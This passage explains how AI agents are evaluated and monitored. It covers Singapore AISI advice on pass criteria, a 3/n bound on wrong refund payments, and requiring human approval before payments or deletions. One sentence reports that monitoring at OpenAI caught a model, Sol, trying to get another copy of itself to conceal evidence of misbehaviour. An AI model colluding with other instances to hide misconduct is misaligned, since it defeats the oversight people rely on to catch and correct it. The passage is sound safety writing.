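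There is no general pass mark either. Singapore AISI suggests comparing a product with its previous version, a similar product or human performance, and naming failures that are unacceptable at any score. Developers must fix those whenever they appear and test again. If a company gives its agent 300 simulated refund requests and finds no payment to the wrong person, the 3/n bound on the rate of wrong payments is 1%. At 10,000 real requests a month, that result doesn't rule out as many as 100 wrong payments.

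Monitoring in use can catch some of what those tests miss, and Singapore AISI considers it essential because an agent's behaviour can change with its tools and users. Monitoring is easier for software agents than for cars because the harness can record every command. When OpenAI monitored its staff's agents, it found cases where Sol tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. But monitoring usually finds a problem only after it has happened. That may be acceptable if the agent has edited a file that someone can restore, but the harness has to stop the command and ask a person before the agent makes a payment or deletes a database.
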